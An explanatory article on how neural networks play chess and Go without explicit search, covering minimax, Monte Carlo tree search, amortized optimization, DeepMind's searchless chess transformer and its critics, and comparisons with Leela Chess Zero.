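# Strong Game Play Without Explicit Search

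## Search, trained policies and amortization

A program plays a game without explicit search when it chooses each move directly from the current position, without generating and comparing the positions that could follow. Chess programs have traditionally relied on search. IBM's Deep Blue and early versions of Stockfish examined huge numbers of continuations and evaluated the resulting positions with hand-written rules. Neural networks later replaced those rules, and some of these networks played well even with the search switched off. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network from Google DeepMind that reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online chess against people. Language models, which learn mainly from text, can also play some chess when they have to answer immediately.

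Strong play without explicit search is surprising because an opponent is trying to make each plan fail, and the obvious defence is to work out the opponent's replies before moving. It remains an open question how far patterns learned in training can replace that calculation.

### Positions, values and the search tree

A *position* is everything about the state of a game that affects how it can continue. In chess, this includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and which castling rights remain. A *move* here means one turn by one player, which chess programmers call a ply. A *policy* gives each legal move in a position a probability. A *value* is a number representing the result a player can expect from a position, for example 1 for a certain win, 0 for a certain loss and 0.5 for a draw. A policy network computes the probabilities and a value network computes the expected result, each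 in a *forward pass*, which is one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, which means both players can see the whole state of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, starts from the fact that every such game has an optimal value function. This function gives the result of perfect play by both sides from any position. The textbook way to compute it is *minimax*, which builds the tree of all possible continuations, records the result at the end of each, and works backwards. Each position gets the highest value among its branches if it is one's own turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

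The full game tree is too large to search in chess or Go. With about *b* legal moves per position and games about *d* moves long, it contains roughly *b* to the power *d* sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues put *b* at 35 and *d* at 80 for chess, and at 250 and 150 for Go, which gives more than 10^123 sequences for chess and more than 10^359 for Go. Practical programs therefore search only part of the tree. They stop after some number of moves and use a value function to estimate the rest, or they follow only the branches to which a policy assigns a reasonable probability.

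A game tree small enough to solve by hand shows what search is for. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The entries are values for White.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Minimax picks B. Move A has the higher average and would be better against an opponent who replied at random, but a competent Black will never allow the 0.9. Hoffmann gives his students a similar tree in *Game Tree Search, Learning Architectures*, where minimax rejects the branch with the highest payoff because reaching it would require the opponent to reply badly.

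*Monte Carlo tree search*, the method in AlphaGo, reaches the same answer more gradually. It runs many simulations, each of which walks down the tree from the present position. At every step the simulation follows the move *a* in position *s* with the highest sum

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *N* is the number of those simulations, and *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move beforehand. The second term directs early simulations towards moves that the network favours, and it shrinks as *N* grows. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds that position and estimates its value. AlphaGo's estimate combines the output of the value network with the result of a quick random playout to the end of the game. The program then updates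 the averages along the path, and after the last simulation it plays the most visited move.

Suppose the simulations in the small tree try each of Black's replies once and then always follow the one that is worse for White. After two visits to each move, A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.55, so A looks better. After three visits to each, the averages are 0.50 and 0.53, and after ten they are 0.36 and 0.51. So a search that stops too early makes the same mistake as a player who averages over replies. Silver and colleagues note that the method converges on optimal play with more simulations.

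A trained policy can output B without visiting any of the four positions in the table. The motive, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, is that we would not need to search if we knew which branch was best. The training data pair many positions with the moves that a search or a strong human player chose in them. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make those moves more probable. If the moves chosen in the data are usually duller and safer than tempting alternatives with a single refutation, board features that tend to accompany a refutation will come to lower A's probability. At play time, the input is only the position before White's move, so the decisive 0.3 does not appear in the computation unless the layers somehow reconstruct it.

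### Amortization

To amortize computation is to spread it over many uses. The term came into machine learning from statistical inference, where *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) describes it as one large initial computation, after which a single application of a function answers each query. In games, the initial computation is training and each query is a position. If training takes *T* units of compute, a search takes *s* per move and a forward pass takes *c*, the trained policy will have used less compute in total than search after *T*/(*s* − *c*) moves.

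The general definition comes from Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. Take a family of problems, one for each context *x*, where the solution *y\**(*x*) is whatever minimizes an objective *f*(*y*; *x*). Solving the problems one at a time means running an optimizer for every *x*. An amortized method instead trains a model *ŷ* with parameters θ to predict the solutions, in the regression case by

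$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\big[\,L(\hat y_\theta(x),\, y^\star(x))\,\big]$$

where *p*(*x*) is the distribution of contexts that come up in training and *L* measures the error. For a board game, *x* is the position, *y* the move, and *f* the negative of the move's value against best replies. Amos makes the same substitution for robot control. (His definition covers continuous solutions, so its use for chess moves is an extension, though the move probabilities that a network outputs are continuous.) The savings can be large: in one of his examples, from image modelling, the learned predictor takes 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality.

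Because one set of weights now serves every context, the prediction for any single context will usually be somewhat worse than one found by a dedicated optimization. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) calls this loss the *amortization gap*. *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2017) makes much the same point about reasoning in general, that reusing old computations is more efficient but introduces some bias. The formula also averages over *p*(*x*), so a model can score very well and still be badly wrong on contexts that seldom came up.

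A lookup table reduces the computation needed for later decisions, as amortization does, but it can only return answers to questions already in it. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, point out that people rarely meet exactly the same question twice, and they take the real problem to be reusing old answers flexibly for new but related questions. On this view, stored results count as amortization if they help with something new. In one of their experiments, people guessed which officers in a military hierarchy would take a bribe. Their answers to a complicated question could be predicted from their answers to a simpler one contained in it, but only when they had answered the simpler one first (a correlation of 0.28, against −0.11 in the other order).

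How well AlphaGo's value network generalized depended on its training data. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, in which hundreds of nearly identical positions share one final result. The network memorized, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. The errors were 0.226 and 0.234, so what it had learned carried over to new positions. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing the game out many times with AlphaGo's strongest policy network, and used a fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

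Like an amortized solution, a rule of thumb such as "take any undefended piece" takes little computation and applies to new positions. But nobody derived it by solving a large sample of positions, and solving more of them will not refine it. I would not rely much on this distinction, though.

The distinction between simple rules and amortized solutions is not sharp, because a strong network might itself be a large collection of such rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, take this possibility seriously, giving the example of a network that favours knight forks because of what a fork looks like on the board. Ten thousand such rules, weighted by their fit to solved positions, would still be an amortized solution, because the term describes when the computation happens, whatever form the stored result takes.

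For the same reason, amortization does not rule out planning inside the network's layers. *Internal look-ahead* means that a forward pass represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. *Internal search* means that it also compares several lines of play. In the small tree, a network with internal look-ahead might represent Black's strong reply to A and rate A lower because of it. A network with internal search would have to represent what follows both A and B and compare them.

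*Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* contrasts amortization with "direct" optimization, such as tree search, and asks whether training a network for amortization could produce direct optimization inside it. The essay judges this hard for present architectures, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no obvious way to branch. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that there are so many possible feed-forward networks that some of them may surprise us. The essay acknowledges that the possibility matters, because a direct optimizer with enough computation can behave quite unlike anything it did before, whereas an amortized one should stay near its training data. A hidden search would therefore make a system less predictable than it looked.

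When a language model writes out reasoning such as "if A, then Black replies...", each word becomes input to the next forward pass, so the total computation is no longer fixed. If the text describes future positions and compares them, the model is doing explicit search in words. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* classes such step-by-step text as a very basic kind of planning. The relevant comparison for a policy network is therefore a language model's *one-shot answer*, a choice made with no reasoning text before it, visible or hidden.

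### Three hard cases

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with, for example, seven or fewer pieces. Programmers build it by working backwards from checkmate, and a program that consults it during a game doesn't generate future positions. This amortizes a large initial computation over many later decisions, in the sense that the work is done once and reused. But the tablebase is only a lookup table, so one built for seven pieces has no entry for a position with eight. It shows that perfect play without search is possible when the table fits in storage, but it isn't evidence about learning.

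Ruoss and colleagues built three kinds of player, two of which run the network once per legal move. The first outputs a probability for every move in a single forward pass. The second takes the position and a candidate move and estimates the value of that move, repeating this for each of the roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position. The third applies each legal move to the board, estimates the value of the resulting position, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. They describe all three as free of explicit search, but on a strict reading the third does search, though only one move deep, because it generates and compares future positions. The practical difference is modest. In the small tree, both value-based players would have to produce something like 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B without examining any of Black's replies, so their knowledge of those replies must come from training.

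A recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can take extra steps on a difficult position. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it doesn't use the objective after training, and semi-amortized if it does, usually over several rounds of improvement. A recurrent network that only updates its own internal values uses neither the rules of the game nor the results of any line of play, so it performs no explicit search and is fully amortized. It loses some of the benefit of amortization, though, because harder positions take more computation at play time. Only an examination of the network could show whether the extra steps amount to internal search. If the program applied the rules of the game to candidate moves between steps, it would be searching, and its classification would change.

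Most strong engines explicitly combine search with amortization. AlphaGo's tree search uses amortized guesses to choose which branches to explore and to avoid playing every line to the end. In this field, "without search" usually means taking the network from such an engine and playing its first guess.

### How to read a rating

Researchers mostly report playing strength as an Elo rating, in which the difference between two players predicts their expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

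$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's. Equal players expect 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent expects about 0.76, and one rated 400 points below expects about 0.09. Silver and colleagues give 79% as the chance of winning with an advantage of 230 points, which agrees with the formula.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected by game results. A 2300 rating from a tournament between programs is therefore not equivalent to a 2300 rating from games against people on a website. A rating also combines results against many opponents into one number, so a program's rating may hardly change even if one opponent has found a way to beat it every time.

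Puzzle ratings look like player ratings, but they measure how hard a puzzle has proved for the people who tried it. Lichess, a free chess site that supplies much of the data in this research, treats each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle, and the puzzle gains points when the solver fails. Someone whose puzzle rating equals the puzzle's has about an even chance of solving it. The rating only loosely reflects how many moves ahead a solver must calculate, because a short combination can be hard to spot and a long forced one easy to follow. Unlike players in a game, solvers also know that the position contains something to find.

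### The argument for doing without search

The case that training can replace search against an opponent has four premises.

1. In a fixed game with full information, the result of search is a function of the position.
2. A network can learn that function well enough for positions it never saw in training.
3. The errors that remain cannot be exploited systematically.
4. The ability also arises without a searching teacher, for example in language models.

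If all four hold, search at play time is convenient in such games but unnecessary for a good enough network. If only the first two hold, the resulting player is strong on average but may be helpless against an opponent who has studied it.

Given the optimal value function, the first premise is close to a theorem, but it depends on what "the position" includes. A chess game can be drawn when the same position occurs three times, so a description of the board without its history can omit something that decides the game. Ruoss and colleagues trained on such descriptions and had to work around the missing history. Real searches are also limited, and an engine that stops after a set time may return different moves on a fast computer and a slow one. The premise also requires full information. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at once and every fixed choice loses to some reply, so the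 policy to learn is a random mixture of choices.

A function may exist even if no network of practical size can learn it, so the second premise is an empirical matter. Amos writes that fully amortized models tend to work best when solutions are predictable and the range of contexts is not too large, and that the methods usually assume the solution changes smoothly with the context almost everywhere. Chess fits these conditions poorly, because shifting one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

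The training formula uses only averages, while the third premise is about worst cases. A network that blunders in one position out of a thousand has an excellent record over ordinary games, but opponents influence which positions arise, and one who can steer every game to a blunder will win every game. Game theorists call the amount that an opponent can gain by playing the best reply to a known strategy its *exploitability*, and low average error does not limit it. Ruoss and colleagues say they cannot rule out weaknesses in their own network that opponents might find by playing it repeatedly, since it plays deterministically.

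How widely the result applies depends on the fourth premise. The usual method is *distillation*, training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to surpass that teacher by much. If distillation were the only method, search would still be needed, but during training instead of play. AlphaGo's policy network is an early sign that there are other methods. It learned first from human expert moves and then from the results of games against earlier versions of itself, with no tree search in either stage. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. However, the human experts had presumably worked out replies before choosing their moves, so the training data reflected some search. Language models are further removed from distillation, since nobody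 gave them an engine's evaluation of each position.

The four premises could hold whether such a network recognizes patterns or plans internally. Jenner and colleagues investigate which it does in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally adds a tree search on top. They ask whether a single forward pass contains something like look-ahead or only a large stock of heuristics about the current position. The chosen move can't distinguish between these, because in the small tree, a network that has learned to avoid positions of a certain shape and a network that represents Black's refutation of A will both output B.

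## A chess transformer trained to imitate a search engine

The best-known experiment on whether a network can learn what a search would have found, in positions it never saw during training, comes from chess. Ruoss and colleagues first published it in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, then revised and retitled the paper in October. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest publicly available engine. In a transformer, every element of the input can influence every other at each layer. Ruoss and colleagues released the networks along with the training dataset, ChessBench.

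### Fifteen billion labels

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023 by people of widely varying strength. They extracted the positions and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. Then they used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. With about 29 legal moves per position, this produced 15.3 billion *action-values*, each an estimate of the result if the player makes that move. They used the games only as a source of realistic positions and did not use the human players' moves as labels.

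*Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, a critical commentary by Yoav Goldberg (2024), estimates that Stockfish examines roughly 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, so each label condenses a large search into one number.

Stockfish reports its judgement in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's worth of advantage. The researchers converted a score of *c* centipawns into a win percentage with the formula that Lichess uses:

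$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A level position has a value of 50%, a one-pawn advantage 59% and a three-pawn advantage 75%. Where Stockfish found a forced mate, they set the value to 100%. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained the network to output a probability for every bin. This turns estimating a number into a classification problem, much like predicting the next word from a fixed vocabulary.

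The network's input is a line of 77 characters that lists the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, the castling rights and a few counters. To evaluate a particular move, one appends a single symbol from a list of 1,968 possible moves. The three trained networks have 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. The two smaller ones have 8 layers and the largest has 16.

Labelling took the equivalent of running Stockfish continuously for 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years. On a set of opening positions, the largest network needed 57 milliseconds per move. The Stockfish teacher needed 1.5 seconds, because it spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move in turn. At those speeds, the network would have to play about 510 million moves to save as much time as the labelling alone took. That is close to the number of labelled positions, because labelling a position takes as long as letting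 the teacher play one move in it.

### Three targets and what they cost

Each of the team's three players was trained on a different target. Here *s* is the position, *a* is a move, *z* is the value at a bin, and *P* is the network's output probability. The training loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer.

With *action-values*, the correct answer is the bin containing Stockfish's value for the move. The player then picks the move with the highest expected value:

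$$a_{\text{AV}}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_i z_i\,P(z_i\mid s,a)$$

With *state-values*, the network sees only a position and predicts its value for the side to move. The player compares the positions *T*(*s*, *a*) that its legal moves lead to, where the opponent is to move, and takes the lowest value:

$$a_{\text{SV}}(s)=\arg\min_{a}\;\sum_i z_i\,P(z_i\mid T(s,a))$$

In *behavioral cloning*, the correct answer is simply the name of Stockfish's best move, and the player picks the most probable one:

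$$a_{\text{BC}}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\;P(a\mid s)$$

In the first version of the paper, Ruoss and colleagues reserve the words "without search" for action-values and behavioral cloning.

The paper compares the targets by training a 9-million-parameter network on each, using the same million games. It then repeats the comparison with exactly 40 million labels for each target. The Elo figures below are relative to behavioral cloning.

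| Target | Passes per move | Labels from 1 million games | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values | one per legal move | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State-values | one per legal move | 55 million | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | one | 55 million | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of action-values over state-values disappears when both are trained on the same amount of data, so it came from having about 30 labels per position instead of one. Behavioral cloning remains about 250 points behind in both comparisons. Its labels contain much less information because they show only which move is best, not whether the second-best was nearly as good or lost a rook. The researchers suspect that training on the teacher's preferences over all moves would close most of this gap. They chose action-values for their main networks.

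### A loss that respects the order of the bins

In the first version, each label put all its probability in one bin, which ignores the order of the bins. If the true value is 62%, a network that puts its probability on 63% gets the same penalty as one that puts it on 5%, as long as both give the correct bin the same small probability.

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, tested an alternative called HL-Gauss on the same chess data, among other problems. It replaces the single correct bin with a small bell curve. For a true value *y*, a bin width *w* and a standard deviation σ, the target probability for the bin centred at *z* is the area of the curve that falls inside that bin:

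$$p_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i+w/2-y}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i-w/2-y}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss becomes the cross-entropy −Σ *p* log *P*, summed over the bins, which now penalises near misses less than distant ones. Farebrother and colleagues set σ to 0.75 bin widths. If the true value lies at the centre of a bin, that bin gets about 49.5% of the probability, its two neighbours get 23% each, and the next two get about 2% each.

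On chess puzzles, HL-Gauss beat single-bin targets and brought the 270-million-parameter network almost level with AlphaZero using tree search. The chess experiments do not show why, but sweeps on Atari video games suggest a reason. In those sweeps, the best σ stayed about the same however many bins the researchers used. They take this as a sign that the loss exploits the ordering of values and does more than reduce overfitting.

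The October version of the chess paper adopts this loss. (It gives σ as about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 128 bins, 0.75 bin widths is about 0.006, so the printed figure looks like a slip.)

### How strong the networks are

The first version of the paper reports the following results. "Agreement" is the share of test positions in which the network picks the teacher's top-ranked move. Only programs played in the tournament, with 400 games per pair, and the organizers set the rating scale by giving the largest network the rating it had earned against bots on Lichess.

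| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess, mostly bots | Lichess, people only | Puzzles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2007 | 2054 | – | 85.5% | 64.2% |
| 136 million | 2224 | 2156 | – | 92.1% | 68.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 93.5% | 69.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2706 | 2713 | – | 99.1% | 100% |

An agreement of 69% is compatible with strong play because many positions offer several moves of nearly equal value.

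A puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds every move of the solution, one position at a time. In the revised version, the largest network solves 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and its teacher, Stockfish, solves 99.8%. The change in the loss function probably accounts for much of the network's improvement, but the teacher's score also changed, so something else in the test must have been different.

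In the tournament, the largest network was rated 407 points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. The distilled network would still beat almost any amateur.

### Size, depth and data

Strong play appeared only when both the network and the dataset were large. With 10,000 training games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 or 1 million games, the overfitting stopped and larger networks consistently did better. Ruoss and colleagues suggest from these trends that such networks could eventually match Stockfish, but they do not claim that this will happen.

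A search proceeds in steps, and a transformer could in principle carry out one step per layer, so a deeper network might represent longer lines of play. The researchers varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant, which made the shallower networks wider.

| Layers | Agreement with teacher | Rank correlation with teacher's move order | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
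| 2 | 54.4% | 0.219 | 62.3% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 0.242 | 76.2% |
| 8 | 62.3% | 0.254 | 81.3% |
| 16 | 62.3% | 0.255 | 80.4% |

Increasing the number of layers from 2 to 8 raises puzzle accuracy by 19 percentage points. Going from 8 to 16 lowers it by one point and barely changes the other measures. That drop is too small to mean much, because with 1,000 puzzles chance alone moves the result by more than a point, and other entries in the paper that appear to describe the same default network range from 81.3% to 84.0%. The researchers conclude that the benefit saturates at around eight layers. This conclusion applies to networks of about 9 million parameters, where sixteen layers have to be narrow. Their 270-million-parameter network is as wide as the 136-million one and has twice as many layers. It is somewhat stronger, but it also has twice the parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect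 of depth.

Two other ablations suggest what limits the student. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per label, 0.5 seconds instead of 0.05, barely changed puzzle accuracy (83.3% against 84.0%). At this scale the network was evidently failing to absorb the labels it already had, so better ones didn't help. The choice of training positions mattered far more. Sampling positions as often as they occur in real games, so that the same openings recurred often, cut puzzle accuracy from 83.3% to 49.9%.

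A convolutional network, the older design that AlphaZero used, solved only 17.3% of the puzzles. This network was untuned, and the researchers expect that a carefully designed one would do much better, so the result is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

### The case against memorization

A network could look strong just by memorizing its training positions, so Ruoss and colleagues checked how many test positions also occur in the training data. Among positions from a thousand games played a month later, 14.7% do, mostly from the first few moves, where there is little variety. The researchers kept these positions because removing them would have made the test unlike real chess. Among the puzzles, 1.33% also appear in the training data. Even if the network had solved all of those from memory, its accuracy on the others would still be 95.3%.

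The networks' limited storage also makes memorization an unlikely explanation for their play. The 270-million-parameter network trained on about 57 labels per parameter, and the 9-million-parameter one on about 1,700. Training went through the data fewer than three times, and none of the three main networks did noticeably better on training positions than on new ones.

However, the overlap figures count only exact matches. Moving a distant pawn that is irrelevant to the tactic makes a puzzle count as "new", even if the training data contain the same combination hundreds of times. The figures rule out a lookup table of whole positions, but not a large store of recurring fragments, which would still count as amortization.

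### What "grandmaster" meant

The title of the first version drew most of the criticism. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that becoming a grandmaster requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for the same player. Subtracting that difference would still leave the network at about 2600, but the post argues that the conversion may not hold for top players, whom Lichess mostly pairs with weaker opponents. Magnus Carlsen's best Lichess rating is 500 points above his best FIDE rating.

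Another concern raised in the post is that the bot's human opponents may not have been typical, because Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically and people have to challenge them. A member of the DeepMind team replied in the comments that the opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters, and that the bot had lost 2 of its 365 games against people and beaten one grandmaster 6–0 at blitz. The post's author then added a note accepting that the bot was as good as described.

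The 6–0 result is meaningful evidence despite the small number of games, because an equal opponent would have at most a 1 in 64 chance of losing all six. The overall record gives a less precise estimate of the rating. If none of the 365 games were draws, the score was 99.5%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 900 points over the average opponent. One more loss would have cut that lead by about 70 points.

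The network's games against people were also all blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. A commenter on the post points out that a player who does no search gains nothing from more time, whereas a human grandmaster gains a good deal. Calling the network a grandmaster suggests strength at the slow time limits used for the title, but Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested it under tournament conditions. The fairest reading is that it played blitz as well as a grandmaster against the opponents it happened to face.

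The same network was rated 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots, so the two ratings are not on the same scale. On a single scale, a player rated 2895 would score 97% against a player rated 2299. Stockfish was rated 2713 against bots, which is lower than the network's rating against humans, though Stockfish wins easily when the two play each other. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the network's ratings.

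- People tend to resign lost positions. Many bots play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win.
- People and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so the ratings of the two groups may have drifted apart.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and bots punish them more reliably than people do.

The team leaves open how much each contributes. Chess masters who reviewed the games found support for the last one. They describe an aggressive style in which the network sacrifices material for long-term pressure and sets opponents difficult problems, sometimes with moves that are objectively wrong. Most of the network's losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, its bishop took a pawn on the edge of the board, and the opponent then won the bishop by advancing a pawn one square.

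If blunders explain much of the gap between the two ratings, the gap bears directly on whether trained intuition can replace search. Good average judgement is enough against opponents who miss the refutation of a blunder, but engines seldom miss it. If the gap instead comes from drift between the two rating pools, it only means that one of the ratings is off.

### Repetition, won positions and borrowed search

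The network cannot learn to recognize that a move is about to produce a draw by threefold repetition, because its input contains no record of earlier positions. Goldberg argues that it therefore hasn't learned the rules of chess, and that an opponent who knew about the flaw could escape with draws from lost positions. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule outside the network that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete a threefold repetition. They concede that the program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. The LessWrong post describes the flaw as minor, because one can play like a grandmaster without knowing the repetition rule as long as opponents don't exploit it.

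Winning positions cause a different problem. The win-percentage formula puts every advantage above about 13 pawns in the top bin, along with every forced mate, however long it takes. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to prefer the quicker win. In one game between the 9-million-parameter version and a person rated 2145, one knight check would have led to mate in three, but the program chose another that led to mate in five. On the next turn it might switch to yet another winning plan, because nothing carries over from turn to turn. Repeated switching can turn a win into a draw or even a loss. Goldberg gives the example of two rooks against a bare king, where almost every rook move keeps the win but only a purposeful series of them ends the game. A grandmaster would never move the rooks aimlessly in that position, as a beginner might.

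The team's remedy was to call Stockfish. When the network rates its top five moves all above 99%, the program has Stockfish confirm this and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. Goldberg objects that this puts search back into a player advertised as having none, and he is right about the complete program. But the damage to the central claim is limited, because Stockfish is used only after the network has reached an overwhelming position on its own, so it cannot have produced the advantage. It does turn some would-be draws into wins, and the Lichess ratings must include some of those. The team describes this as a fix for games against people and bots, so the puzzle results are the cleaner measure of what the network can do alone.

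Goldberg's broader complaint is that many readers thought a transformer had learned chess by watching games, when it had learned from 15 billion evaluations that a superhuman expert produced by search, and the program gave it only legal moves to choose from. He calculates that someone who analysed a game a minute for sixteen hours a day would need 28.5 years to get through 10 million games, yet there are grandmasters aged thirteen. He adds that the paper never claimed otherwise. Ruoss and colleagues have a partial answer to the point about legal moves. Their behavioral-cloning network could choose any of the 1,968 moves, and it chose a legal one in at least 99.5% of positions. An action-value network can't pass this test, because Stockfish supplied no values for illegal moves and training never corrected the network's outputs for them.

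### Later networks and the distance to the teacher

The first version also called its largest network the strongest engine without explicit search, as far as its makers knew. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero disagreed within the month. Their project, Lc0 (2024), tested its own networks on Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800. When moves were chosen by the value of the resulting position, its latest networks were clearly ahead of DeepMind's. The latest network's policy, which needs only one forward pass, also did better than DeepMind's value-based player. The comparison is rough, because the developers were testing their own product and took DeepMind's scores from a published chart instead of running both sets of networks on the same puzzles. That latest network is a transformer called BT4. Around the same time, Leela's developers rated its raw policy nearly 300 Elo above that of their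 best convolutional network, according to a forum post by Matovic, *Lc0 Blog Post*.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, ran a better-controlled comparison. Each of their players played 1,000 games against DeepMind's largest network from the same openings, and all were tested on the same puzzle set. Their main network has 243 million parameters and learned from 500 million self-play games by an earlier Leela-style network using tree search. Each input element stands for one square of the board, and extra learned terms describe how every pair of squares is related. In ordinary transformers, nearby elements tend to influence each other most, but on a chessboard a bishop may matter more to a square at the far end of its diagonal than to the one beside it.

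| Player | Elo | Puzzles | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters (first version) | 2299 | 93.5% | 427 billion |
| Monroe and Chalmers, policy | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| Monroe and Chalmers, value of each resulting position | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2706 | 99.1% | – |

The policy player matches DeepMind's network in a single forward pass, with about a thirtieth of the computation. It is only 38 points weaker than its value-based counterpart, whereas DeepMind's behavioral cloning player trailed DeepMind's value-based players by about 250 points. The suspicion that single-pass play suffers mainly from poor labels therefore looks right, though the two experiments differ in many other ways. With the revised loss, DeepMind's network solves 95.4% of the puzzles, which puts it ahead of the policy player again.

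On this evidence, the gap to Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move has narrowed from 407 Elo points to 321 but has not closed, and the share of missed puzzles has fallen from 6.5% to 2.4%. In the chess paper, presented at NeurIPS at the end of 2024, Ruoss and colleagues still described perfect distillation as "beyond reach". *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a similar network on the output of Stockfish 17. *Chessformer* (2026) distilled Leela Chess Zero into a 191-million-parameter network and reports gains in searchless play that carried over when the full engine used the network. Neither result shows a searchless player as strong as the search engine it was trained to imitate.

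In an independent test, ratings did not rise steadily with network size. *CHSM8* (2026), which is mainly about a chess transformer that follows instructions on playing style, had each of DeepMind's networks play 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish weakened to a nominal 2000 Elo. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2403, the 136-million one 2584 and the 270-million one 2505. The confidence intervals of the two larger networks do not overlap. But both scored about 95% of the points, and at that level the 79-Elo gap between them reflects a difference of less than two points per hundred games. Two of the three new players in *CHSM8* scored better against the 136-million network than against the 270-million one, and the third scored worse. The 270-million network may have little or no advantage in actual games, despite its lead on puzzles.

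Recent claims about strength are hardly more careful. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) takes the "grandmaster-level" label for BT4's policy from Leela's developers and adds a 5–0 record against one person rated above 2100. Ignoring draws, a player rated 2300 would achieve that about a quarter of the time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites 2895 for DeepMind's network in the same sentence as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, the engines' ratings on a computer chess list in April 2026. These ratings aren't comparable, because the list ranks programs against programs at long time limits, while the 2895 comes from blitz games against people. The list still gives some idea of how much room for improvement remains, because Stockfish at full strength is much stronger than it was with the short time limit used to label ChessBench.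 *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured one network with and without search on a single scale and found that 100,000 searches per move added 1,593 Elo points.

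## What search adds to trained intuition in networks and in people

DeepMind's chess transformer learned from Stockfish, an existing engine that did not change during training. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, started with only the rules and had to generate its own training data. Its network guides a tree search, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network trains on the results. Self-play therefore removes the outside expert but still relies on search during training. Because the finished network can play with or without search, researchers can also measure how much strength it loses when search is switched off.

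### How self-play turns search into intuition

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this method *expert iteration*. It has a slow expert, which is a tree search, and a fast apprentice, which is a neural network. Each round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records the result.
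3. Training adjusts the apprentice to predict those results.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its search, and the next round begins.

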